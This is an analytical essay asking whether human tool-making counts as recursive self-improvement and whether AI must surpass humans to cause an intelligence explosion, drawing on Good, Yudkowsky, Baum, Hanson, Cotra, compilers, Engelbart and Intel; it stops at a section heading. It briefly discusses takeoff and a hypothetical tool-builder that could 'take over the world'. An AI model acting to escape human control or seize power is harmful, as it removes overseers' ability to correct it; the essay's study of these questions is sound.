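# Do Humans Already Self-Improve, and Must AI Surpass Them Before a Takeoff?

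## The case for an intelligence explosion and the objection from human beings

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems and each round of progress speeds up the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. One objection is that humans have always had human-level intelligence and have used it to improve their tools, methods and, for some decades now, programs. This has produced a good deal of progress but no explosion, so it is not obvious why a machine that merely matched humans would cause one.

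### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a paragraph for the argument. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
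4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The third step rests on the idea that if human designers managed to build the first such machine, a designer who far surpasses them should be able to build a better one. An explosion also requires that the process repeat and that the gains not dwindle from round to round. Good asserts this with the word "unquestionably" but gives no argument for it. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing assumption as a "proportionality thesis". The thesis is that, within a certain class of systems, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that these systems can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, takes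 this to be the central issue. The thesis may well be false, for instance if good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Good wrote that the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Shorter quotations leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* reproduces the longer passage that includes it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

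Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had proposed a lower starting point. He imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, reaching "the level of the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good then expected an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before it. Since Newton was human, this version starts somewhere near the top of the human range, whereas the 1965 definition starts far above it.

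### Takeoff, recursive self-improvement and parity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and much of the disagreement is about how long it would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, as Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, in a definition quoted by Cunningham (2026) in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would involve much faster growth than the economist Robin Hanson described in 2008, when he estimated that the world economy doubled about every fifteen years.

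An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff could happen, and it requires a lot of growth. Thorstad, who doubts that there will be one, calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most authors therefore model the explosion with hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the one before and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Nobody expects literal infinity, but the numbers give an idea of the kind of growth people mean when they say that human history has had no intelligence explosion.

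Recursive self-improvement means feedback from a system's abilities to the improvement of those abilities. Writers disagree about how strong the feedback must be to earn the name. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, sort the usages in a note that does not necessarily reflect METR's own view:

- Any feedback at all counts for Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the discussion forum LessWrong.
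- Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.
- Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve it for full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

Clark does not always use the phrase in its strict sense. Cunningham also quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system is smart enough to design its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up and the speedup compounds. None of these usages requires a single program rewriting its own code, though the phrase suggests one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure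 together.

Whether people already self-improve depends on the definition. If any feedback counts, they plainly do, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this loose definition could fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. If the feedback must produce accelerating growth, the answer depends on economic history. A definition that requires full autonomy is harder to apply to people, because human engineers build the next generation of tools without outside help but have never designed their own successors.

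Parity here means that AI does AI research as well as a competent human researcher, and no better. The definition doesn't cover the AI's cost, speed or number of copies. Ajeya Cotra uses the word differently in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She defines milestones by how removing the humans or the AIs would affect progress in a field. AI reaches "adequacy" when removing all the humans would no longer halt the work completely, "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. Cotra expects humans still to be better at many important subtasks when AI first reaches parity in her sense. A very large number of AIs, each somewhat worse than a good researcher, could reach it.

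### The objection

Written out as an argument, the objection is short:

1. Human beings have human-level intellect.
2. They have long applied it to improving their tools, methods and programs.
3. No intelligence explosion followed.
4. So human-level intellect does not suffice for one.

Programmers are the best example of people improving their own tools, since they use programs to write programs. Someone who writes a better debugging tool this year can use it for everything she writes next year, including the next debugging tool. If human-level work on one's own tools were enough to start a runaway process, we would look for it in software.

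The physicist David Deutsch made a related point in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He saw no reason to treat AI as an exception among technologies, because "we already have billions of humans". Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, roughly that any person could in principle explain whatever any other person can. On that view, a thinking machine would be one more person among billions. His interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast found this hard to accept and asked whether somebody who cannot total a bank deposit slip could have created the theory of quantum computing. The interviewer also doubted that people can easily expand the memory and speed of their brains.

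*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a LessWrong page that quotes Deutsch's remark among many others, replies that speed, copying and coordination of goals would make digital minds transformative even without any other advantage. It also quotes the chip executive T. J. Rodgers, who compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now". The page answers Rodgers with "Not true" and gives no argument.

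That is too quick, but so is Rodgers's remark. The absence of an explosion is evidence against its possibility only if the ingredients were already in place. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where the operators withdrew a control rod in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Then Enrico Fermi, who had done the calculations, ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. An onlooker who knew only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky says he intends no argument by analogy, and the story gives no reason to think that AI would be the step that sets off an explosion. But it shows why Rodgers needs the further premise that the ingredients were already in place. The numbered argument includes such a premise, that human-level intellect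 has been working on its own tools for a very long time.

Yudkowsky also describes a position close to the objection, which he calls "intelligence combustion" and cautiously attributes to Hanson. World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as clever agents have made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds, and on this view a change from carbon to silicon is no reason to expect a different pattern. A single AI would contribute a tiny fraction of the progress made by an economy of more than seven billion people, so growth would pick up gradually as AI labour got cheaper and did more of the work. Even if human-level minds do not cause an intelligence explosion, though, the world could still change faster than anyone has experienced. Hanson predicted that an economy of this kind would have a doubling time of between a month and a year.

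The claim that no explosion followed is also less certain than it looks. Cunningham cites David Roodman's 2020 model of gross world product, in which output has historically grown faster than exponentially and, projected forward, reaches infinity in finite time. If Roodman is right about the historical pattern, people's improvements to their own methods did compound, but very slowly. The third premise would then have to be narrowed to the claim that no explosion happened on the timescale of a takeoff.

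### Which claims the objection threatens

None of this contradicts Good's 1965 argument, which is about a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. No human being does that, so the history of human tool-making doesn't test what such a machine would do. Chalmers's argument also begins with artificial intelligence of greater than human level, which he calls AI+, so both he and Good could fully accept the objection's conclusion.

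The objection from human beings is a problem for anyone who thinks AI need only match humans to start an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. An objector can fairly ask why humans, who are already at that level, never set off the same chain. The objection also partly applies to Good's 1962 essay, because the world has had a Newton, and he transformed physics but did not go on to produce a better Newton.

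In April 2026, Cotra guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be short because at parity there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI, compared with thousands now.

That reason also exposes a gap in the objection. Human-level intellect has not been enough *under the conditions in which humans have had it*, which include slow brains, long childhoods and a limited supply of researchers. To conclude that it is not enough in general, the objector must also assume that AI at parity would work under conditions that are no more favourable in any way that matters. Someone who believes that parity is enough will deny this, usually by pointing out that AI could be copied and run faster.

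### Two ambiguities

"Self-improve" has so far covered many activities, including learning a subject, writing a tool, training a student and redesigning a brain. The objection's second premise is about tools, methods and programs, which people have certainly improved. Yudkowsky replies, on behalf of those who expect an explosion, that people could not reinvest any of their gains from agriculture, science and computers in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in their neural circuitry, whereas an AI could reinvest in its own equivalents of all these. On this view, people have achieved only weak self-improvement, which means improving what they work on and with while leaving the thing that does the improving mostly unchanged. Strong self-improvement would mean changing that thing itself.

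Good seems to have seen the difference. His infant Newton, unlike the historical one, is taught how it is built. When he considered that machine intelligence might have a limit, he wrote that the main hope of an explosive development would then lie in "specially bred men and women". That would mean changing the people themselves, and he did not suggest that ordinary people with better instruments would be enough.

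This alone is not enough to dismiss the objection, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that recursive self-improvement can run through a whole system of AI agents, humans, evaluators and computers. If so, a laboratory of people with notebooks and compilers is also a system that improves things, and its members have been altering it for as long as laboratories have existed, even if their neurons stayed the same. How far humans have already tested recursive self-improvement therefore depends on whether we count only the brain as the improver or the whole laboratory.

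The term "human-level" is also unclear. Good compares his machine with an individual, "any man however clever". Muehlhauser and Salamon measure the outcome against humanity as a whole, Deutsch counts billions of people, and Cotra counts the thousands who work on AI. The objection shifts between these meanings too. Its first premise is true of a single person, but its second concerns methods and programs that large communities built up over generations. If "human-level" means the level of one person, the objection looks very strong, since even whole communities of such minds have produced no explosion. An AI could instead match the team that designed it, which might be a few hundred people with unusual skills. Or it could match the entire research community, in which case the world would contain two research communities instead of one, which has no precedent in human history.

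## What counts as self-improvement

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguishes weak self-improvement, as in human history, from strong self-improvement, as in a self-modifying AI. Four years later Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky that he saw no real difference between the two.

### Improver and content

Yudkowsky divides improvement into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, which receives them. In these terms, self-improvement is strong only when changes to the content base also make the improver more intelligent.

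Weak self-improvement can be fast and can involve feedback, but the feedback stays within the content, such as knowledge or adaptations. Yudkowsky's examples are human culture and the evolution of the hominids, the family that includes humans. In culture, acquiring knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, so knowledge can snowball while brains stay the same. In evolution, one adaptation makes another possible, although natural selection itself doesn't get any better at producing adaptations.

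Yudkowsky's hypothetical example of strong self-improvement is a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand and modify itself, that rewrites one of its components. The AI is then partly responsible for how that component works, so anything that makes the AI smarter, including later work by its programmers, may let it improve the component again. Yudkowsky adds that this second improvement may not make a third possible. If the AI can only improve a few small parts of itself, he expects the effects to be small compared with what the programmers achieve.

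In February 2002, on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel discussed how deep a change must go to count as strong self-improvement. Goertzel described three brains: one that learns new ways of learning while its low-level algorithms stay fixed, one that could add neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals, and one that could replace its neurons altogether. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky (2002) counted the last two as strong self-improvement and the first as weak, although many people would offer learning how to learn as the best example of human self-improvement.

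### Baum's objection

Baum discussed the distinction on the same list. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) quotes Baum's message at length and answers it point by point.

Baum suggests that the top level of an intelligent system may know very little. It could be an auctioneer that compares bids from other parts of the system and picks the highest. The auctioneer can stay the same forever while the parts below it improve, and Baum thinks the result could be just as intelligent as a system that kept rewriting its top level. He suspects that animals evolved this way. Bacteria already had a simple unit that picked the best available option, and evolution then mostly refined the information that reached it. If so, the part of us that never changes does not limit how far we can improve.

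Baum's working assumption is that language explains the gap between human and ape intelligence, because it let people pass "thought-programs" to one another and improve them over many generations. He denies that these programs are merely external to the mind. He regards theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, as a complicated program that people have extended partly through bedtime stories and fiction. He says the axiomatic method and recursion are also human discoveries, and that anyone who learns them becomes more intelligent "in a core way". He argues that evolution has also become better at evolving, for instance by finding useful chunks that it can recombine. Baum therefore holds that both of Yudkowsky's examples of a constant improver have become better at improving.

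### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky keeps the distinction but drops some of his earlier wording. He would now describe cultural growth as accelerating rather than exponential, and he claims only that it should be possible to build minds that improve themselves strongly.

He thinks the auctioneer is irrelevant. An AI can turn its whole intelligence to improving itself, and it makes little difference whether the hard work happens at the top level or lower down. This seems right, but it also affects his own side's argument. If an AI with a fixed top level can still improve itself strongly, then human self-improvement cannot be weak just because some part of a human never changes. It must matter how much of the work that part does.

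Yudkowsky argues that human thinking ability comes mostly from the brain. He grants that a lot of our mental software may be cultural, but he describes cultural instructions as ways of pulling levers on an enormously complex machine that people didn't build. Someone who hears the advice to try to falsify her theories may learn something important about how to think, but carving the same advice on a rock has no effect. The bonobo Kanzi picked up some human culture but could not handle a college education. A child raised in isolation may not be much more capable than a chimpanzee, but Yudkowsky does not conclude that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in culture. He compares the case to a child raised in total darkness, who would end up blind even though light does not contain the software of the visual cortex.

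These examples show that culture needs a human brain to work on, but not that the axiomatic method leaves the improver unchanged. A mathematician who has learned the method is better able to find further methods, so the method does feed back to the improver, unless "improver" means the brain alone.

Yudkowsky also points out, in what he calls a "cheap shot", that nobody can think their neurons into running at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz. He thinks changes at lower levels give more power ("The further down you reach, the more power"), and he expects the brain's low-level algorithms, its "firmware", to have as much room for improvement as the hardware, since evolution produced both.

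This is mainly a difference in access, not the difference in kind that Baum had asked for. It is still a good reason to treat people and AIs differently, because people's changes to themselves stop at a certain depth and an AI's might not. The slogan about power is less certain. Yudkowsky himself points out in his 2002 paper that changes at the lowest level also do the most damage. Altering the way DNA specifies amino acids, for example, would wreck almost everything above it unless millions of other changes came at the same time. He thinks intelligent designers can coordinate changes in a way that evolution cannot. Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, doubts that anyone could do this for a mind. He compares minds to cities, whose parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to manage a vast redesign. If Hanson is right, the deepest changes could be very powerful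 but hard to make successfully.

The two also disagreed about how hard it is to find better mental software. Baum called the problem NP-hard, which roughly means that every known method can require a search that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. He thought this was why it took millions or billions of brains. Yudkowsky replied that in NP-hard problems, small improvements to a solution do not accumulate, because a change in one place breaks something elsewhere, yet evolution found better brains in small steps. He accepted that the search might become NP-hard later, but expected an AI to be far ahead of humans by then. Evolution's record does suggest that improvements were available all the way up to the human level, but not how many remain above it.

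### Brains, culture and machines

In 2008 Yudkowsky addressed the people who say that humanity is already self-improving, or even already in an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, sorts the causes behind a piece of work such as a bridge into five levels:

1. The metacognitive level is whatever built the mind, which for humans is natural selection.
2. The cognitive level consists of the brain's own algorithms, which people cannot observe from the inside.
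3. Metaknowledge consists of discoveries about how to discover, such as science.
4. Knowledge includes facts such as how gravity works.
5. The object level is the particular problem, in this case building the bridge.

If an AI writes a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, it can replace the one it uses itself. Ordinary work at the object level has then changed the cognitive level, which writing a chess program would not do. Yudkowsky holds that people have never made this kind of change to themselves, but he allows that science and professional specialisation changed the pace of progress, which is much of what Baum had claimed.

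Yudkowsky argues that brains improved at a steady or mildly accelerating rate under constant natural selection, and that technology grew exponentially or a little faster with roughly constant brains. If the end of this chain now feeds back into its beginning, he predicts that progress should "either flatline or blow up", since anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. One commenter found this convincing only if nothing else in the process acts as a brake. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of a brake, other than diminishing returns, that an AI could not simply remove.

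Other commenters objected to Yudkowsky's focus on the brain. One wanted him to treat people and their equipment as single cybernetic entities, because people absorb culture and then add machinery. In this commenter's view, someone who looks only at the neurons will miss most of the change. Another pointed out that brains change too, since people grow new cells in the hippocampus throughout life, and people born blind who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant that the rules of adaptation are constant, not the connections between neurons.

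That deals with the braille readers but not with the cybernetic entities. Hanson came closer to the real disagreement in his comment on the post, where he wrote that anything new can look unprecedented or familiar depending on which abstractions one emphasises, so the issue is which abstractions are most relevant. Yudkowsky thought it was a weak response to pick an abstraction too coarse to describe the new feedback loop and then extrapolate from trends that lacked that loop.

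Both views could be right under their own definitions of the improver. If the improver includes culture and machines, people have been doing strong self-improvement for thousands of years. But that improver is more than a human intellect, and one important part of it, the brain, has barely changed. If only the brain counts, people have done almost no strong self-improvement, so their history is poor evidence about what it would lead to. One commenter considered feedback between generations of thinking equipment ancient, but still expected a dramatic change once humans drop out of the loop and it can run at full speed.

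### Schooling, drugs and editable minds

Particular cases are easier to judge if we ask what changes and whether that change makes the next one easier. Knowing what changed doesn't always tell us whether the next change will be easier.

Schooling changes what pupils know and, to some extent, how well they study. Some of this improves later schooling, because well-taught people can become better teachers and write better textbooks. But each child has to start from the beginning, with much the same brain as earlier generations had. *Recursive self improvement*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, classifies the progress people make by passing on knowledge as self-improvement, but not as recursive self-improvement. It predicts that if people never learned to modify their brains, new discoveries would eventually require more knowledge than anyone could gain in a lifetime. Dividing the work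 among specialists can delay this, but each specialist still has only one lifetime to learn.

Literacy is a better case for Baum. It changes the connections in a reader's brain, gives her a memory outside it, and makes almost everything else easier to learn, including methods of learning. So the feedback is strong in the ordinary sense, even though Yudkowsky would classify it as weak because the brain's rules of adaptation stay the same. But while someone who has learned to read can go on to read more and faster, she cannot become literate a second time and get another gain of the same size.

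A programmer who learns a better method, such as testing each small piece of code before writing the next, becomes more skilled and writes better programs. But this is recursive self-improvement only if the method also helps her find better methods. In an online discussion of whether humans self-improve recursively, two participants disagreed about whether pianists do this. One argued that a master can learn a new piece far faster than a beginner, so practice has improved the ability to improve. The other replied that a master at forty does not learn suitable pieces vastly faster than the same person did as a prodigy at twelve, and that most practice improves playing rather than practising. Neither offered measurements. Both could be right if learning to learn has a large effect early on and then levels off, as one might also expect for the programmer.

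Stimulant drugs show that a deep change to the improver can produce little or no self-improvement. They alter the brain's chemistry for a few hours, which in Goertzel's scheme is closer to redesign than to learning. But the person who takes the pill usually didn't invent it, and being more alert today doesn't make tomorrow's pill any stronger. There would be a feedback loop if pharmacologists on stimulants developed better stimulants, though the body would still limit the dose.

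Genetic engineering could go deeper by changing the genes that build the brain. When a commenter asked whether people who did this would qualify, Yudkowsky replied that he expected slow returns, because we understand little about how genes affect brains and each generation takes eighteen years to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would have a huge effect on society but would not be an intelligence explosion.

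An uploaded human, a person whose brain runs as a program on a computer, could in principle change any part of that program. One participant in the discussion about pianists once had an overactive thyroid, which gave him a pronounced mental boost that his body could not sustain. He thought an upload could make that boost permanent and add the effects of other drugs without harming organs. He expected this to give the upload a great advantage over people with ordinary bodies, but probably not superintelligence. A sceptic in the same discussion asked whether having the source code of Windows would enable anyone to improve it fundamentally. Someone replied that a program is much easier to improve from its source code than from a record of its memory. But the brain, unlike source code, was not written for people to read, so an upload might have complete access to its own workings and very little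 idea what to do with them.

An uploaded programmer is the most useful case for the question of parity. On the first day she is no more intelligent than she was before, but she can now work on her own algorithms, and can experiment on copies of herself in case an edit goes wrong. If this led to rapid progress, human-level intelligence would have been enough, given the right access. If it led nowhere, the cause might be too little intelligence or a brain too tangled to improve, and we could not tell which from the result.

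### A toy example

Improvement can compound when a program improves itself. Suppose a program's quality starts at 1 and each cycle of work adds 0.1 times the improver's skill. If a programmer whose skill stays at 1 does the work, quality reaches 3 after twenty cycles. If the program does the work and its skill always equals its quality, each cycle multiplies quality by 1.1, so quality reaches about 6.7 after twenty cycles.

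Now suppose improvements get harder to find, so the gain of 10 percent halves every cycle, to 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. The self-improving program levels off near 1.21. A program improved by a programmer of constant skill, with the same shrinking gains, would level off at 1.20.

| Quality after | 1 cycle | 5 cycles | 10 cycles | 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant skill, steady gains | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
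| Skill equal to quality, steady gains | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| Constant skill, gains halve each cycle | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Skill equal to quality, gains halve each cycle | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Strong self-improvement more than doubles the final result with steady gains, but adds about one percent with halving gains. From the second cycle onwards, a strong improver with halving gains is behind an ordinary programmer with steady gains. The distinction between weak and strong depends on where the feedback enters, not on how large it is. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2002, when he warned that feedback to the underlying system "does not imply strong effects". *Sustained Strong Recursion* similarly compares a program that speeds itself up once to somebody who buys a single bond, whereas sustained growth requires reinvesting the interest.

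However, the top row of the table understates human culture by leaving out the feedback within the content. Suppose that the programmer's skill stays at 1 but that everything already in the program makes it proportionally easier to add more. Each cycle again multiplies quality by 1.1, so quality again reaches 6.7 after twenty cycles. We therefore cannot tell from the growth curve alone whether self-improvement was weak or strong. If both kinds of feedback operate at once, each cycle adds 0.1 times the *square* of quality, which gives about 6.1 after ten cycles and more than 16,000 after fifteen. This case comes closest to Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a break with the past, which is that people already had the feedback within the content and an AI would add feedback to the improver.

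The example also makes Yudkowsky's choice between flatlining and blowing up look less strict. If the gains shrink more slowly, to 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, quality keeps rising but never explodes. It reaches 1.42 times its starting level after twenty cycles and takes more than six hundred to double. Yudkowsky would probably call this a flatline, since in *Hard Takeoff*, posted the next day, he applied the word to an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. Whether that is fair depends on how long a cycle takes.

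In practice, people and programs would work on the same code. *Simplistic models of capability growth*, a message to the SL4 list, describes an engineer and her system improving the system together until its contributions surpass hers. Suppose the system starts at a quality of 1, and in every cycle she adds 0.1 and the system adds 1 percent of its own quality. In the first cycle the system contributes a tenth as much as she does. It overtakes her after about sixty cycles, when quality reaches 10. Alone, she would have brought it to 7 by then. For most of that time the work would look like ordinary engineering, even though the strong feedback was there from the first cycle.

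## Compilers, laboratories and companies that improve their own tools

Engineers have been using their tools to build better ones in this way for decades. Compilers compile new versions of themselves, and chip makers design chips on computers that run on their earlier chips. These cases test the objection from human self-improvement better than reading or piano practice does, because people deliberately used the product in the process that made it. None of them led to a takeoff, for reasons that differ from case to case.

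### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a processor can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so the program does the same job faster. Since a compiler is a program, it can compile its own source code.

A programmer thinks of a new optimisation, adds it to a compiler's source code, and compiles that source with the old compiler. The resulting program applies the optimisation to everything it compiles, but doesn't benefit from it, because the old compiler produced it. She then uses this program to compile the same source again, and the second program both applies the optimisation and runs faster because of it. If she compiles the source a third time, using the second program, she gets an exact copy of the second program. This is because the first and second programs follow the same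 source code, so they produce the same output from the same input, even though the second is faster. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, test it by building it in three stages and treating any difference between the second and third as a sign that something has gone wrong.

This loop makes the compiler faster but no better at finding new kinds of optimisation, so the programmer has to think of another optimisation to get a further gain.

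The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes a less abrupt case in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, crediting it to Francis Heylighen. In his illustrative figures, a program that optimises other programs might make itself 20 percent more efficient on the first application and 3 percent on the second, and after a few more rounds it would reach a fixed point where nothing improves. The second gain is possible because the program is a supercompiler, which can restructure code thoroughly enough to expose simplifications that it missed the first time. If every gain were 15 percent of the one before, as 3 is of 20, the total gain in efficiency would never exceed about 24 percent.

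The science fiction author Ted Chiang argued against the intelligence explosion in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, using compilers as an example. According to *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a reader's summary that borrows the essay's title, one compiler builds a second, the second recompiles itself as a third, and the improvement ends there. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang as saying that an explosion looks less plausible the more one examines the assumptions behind it. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but only at the level of civilisation as a whole. Jetse de Vries mostly agrees with this in *Until Its Time Comes*.

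The compiler shows that a program can improve its own code once and then have nothing to add, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, thinks the analogy is good but that Chiang partly misreads it, and separately points out that a machine-learning model can use as much computing power as it is given. If an AI found a way to halve the cost of training, its developers could train a larger model for the same money, and the larger model might be better at finding such savings. A compiler that runs twice as fast has no comparable way to get better at optimizing code. The AI's second saving could still be much smaller than its first, in which case its improvement would level off too.

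### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, tried to build a self-improvement loop that included people. *Augmenting Human Intellect*, his 1962 paper, proposed computer tools that would make their users better at intellectual work, including designing the next set of tools. He then led a skilled team that spent years building the tools. In a single demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, he showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, interactive text editing and video conferencing.

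Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in November 2008, when he and Yudkowsky were debating whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve those same tools in a rapid burst until it could "take over the world". He thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart had seen early that computer tools could improve one another unusually well, and he had known in some detail what they would look like. Engelbart never claimed his team would take over the world, but Hanson asked what odds of doing so would have been reasonable. If the odds were poor even for Engelbart, readers had some reason to doubt a similar story about an AI.

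Yudkowsky replied on 26 November 2008. *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, a later notice on LessWrong, summarises his answer: the mouse made people more productive, but it did not make them much better at increasing productivity further.

Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that most intellectual labour is hidden from the person doing it. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting text on a screen is far better than using a typewriter. But if he overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from the typewriter's limitations, an expected gain of 20 percent becomes 2 percent, because the software cannot help the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences and arguments. Yudkowsky also mentions a science fiction author who went back to the typewriter because he was tempted to polish too much on a word processor.

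Yudkowsky uses the letter *k*, borrowed from reactor physics, for how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. A first gain *g* leads to a second gain of *gk*, a third of *gk*² and so on, which add up to *g*/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1. An initial gain of 20 percent grows to about 22 percent if *k* is 0.1 and to 200 percent if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky thinks *k* was far below 1 for Engelbart's tools, but he gives no measurements and says he is inferring a lot from a single paper.

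Yudkowsky's second argument, which doesn't depend on how writing works, is that a laboratory gets most of its technical progress from outside. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. He notes that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that slow them down by more than that. So Engelbart could keep his tools to himself and gain a small advantage, or sell them and give everyone the same small advantage, but he could not get far ahead of everyone else.

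I find the second argument more convincing.

This explanation doesn't depend on a guess about what makes writing difficult, and it fits what happened to Engelbart's ideas, which other people developed into products over several decades. It also makes the case less useful as a test. One commenter on the debate thought that the UberTool had in effect succeeded, but through the whole computer industry rather than Engelbart's team, since nobody could design a modern processor without the previous generation of processors. Another pointed out that a computer mouse could not produce Windows XP by itself. That took tens of thousands of hours of skilled labour, as well as factories and money.

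Hanson asked one of his readers why a self-improving AI should be so much more autonomous than a team that improves its own tools. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the AI doing the intellectual work that Engelbart's team took from the outside world. An AI that could do only part of that work would still depend on others for the rest, much as Engelbart's team did.

### Intel and its own chips

A large chip maker does far more of its own research than Engelbart's laboratory did. The software engineer Ramez Naam used Intel as his main example in a 2010 piece, which Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes at length. Intel's engineers use computers to design each generation of processors. The faster processors make those computers more powerful, so when engineers design the next generation, the computers can run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work from the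 hundreds of people on each chip.

Naam calls such companies self-improving superintelligences, because people working together with software and large stores of knowledge can do things that no individual can. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) notes that he returned to the example that year. The economist Glen Weyl similarly says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligences.

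Yet Intel did not take off. Naam observes that its percentage growth slowed as it got larger, and that the same was true of Google's revenue, staff and number of servers. He concludes that positive feedback is powerful but that negative feedback usually slows it down.

Revenue is an odd measure of this loop, however, because a company can stop growing when it runs out of customers, even if its products continue to improve. Intel's processors kept improving, and for decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. This steady doubling was neither a takeoff nor a fixed point like a compiler's. Keeping up the pace also took a growing number of researchers, so the feedback alone was not enough to sustain it.

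Naam gives no figure for how much a faster chip shortens the design of the next one, but a hypothetical example shows why even a large effect need not lead to runaway improvement. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design, 18 for engineers' work and 6 for computing, and each chip is twice as fast as the last. If only the computing speeds up, the design time falls towards 18 months but never below it. If the engineers were programs running on the latest chip, the whole design time would halve with every generation.

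| Months to design | 1st chip | 2nd chip | 3rd chip | 4th chip | 5th chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only computing speeds up | 24 | 21 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 18.4 |
| Engineers speed up too | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the lower row, any number of generations would fit into 48 months. Nobody could build factories that fast, so some other limit would soon set the pace. Intel's actual history belongs to the upper row, so we can't use it to determine how far the process in the lower row would get.

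Yampolskiy similarly says that a system that merely acquires more memory has not improved itself recursively, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory might have. Intel would pass that test. But he argues that when scientists use better software tools to build better AI, "we can't really talk about self-improvement", because the scientists are not enhanced. He classifies this as indirect recursive improvement.

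Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could replace the people in Intel's loop. AI could do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and AI and robots could also build the chips. A separate feedback loop in software requires no new chips. Naam's example contains versions of the hardware loops, but people do the research in them.

### Civilisation as a self-improving system

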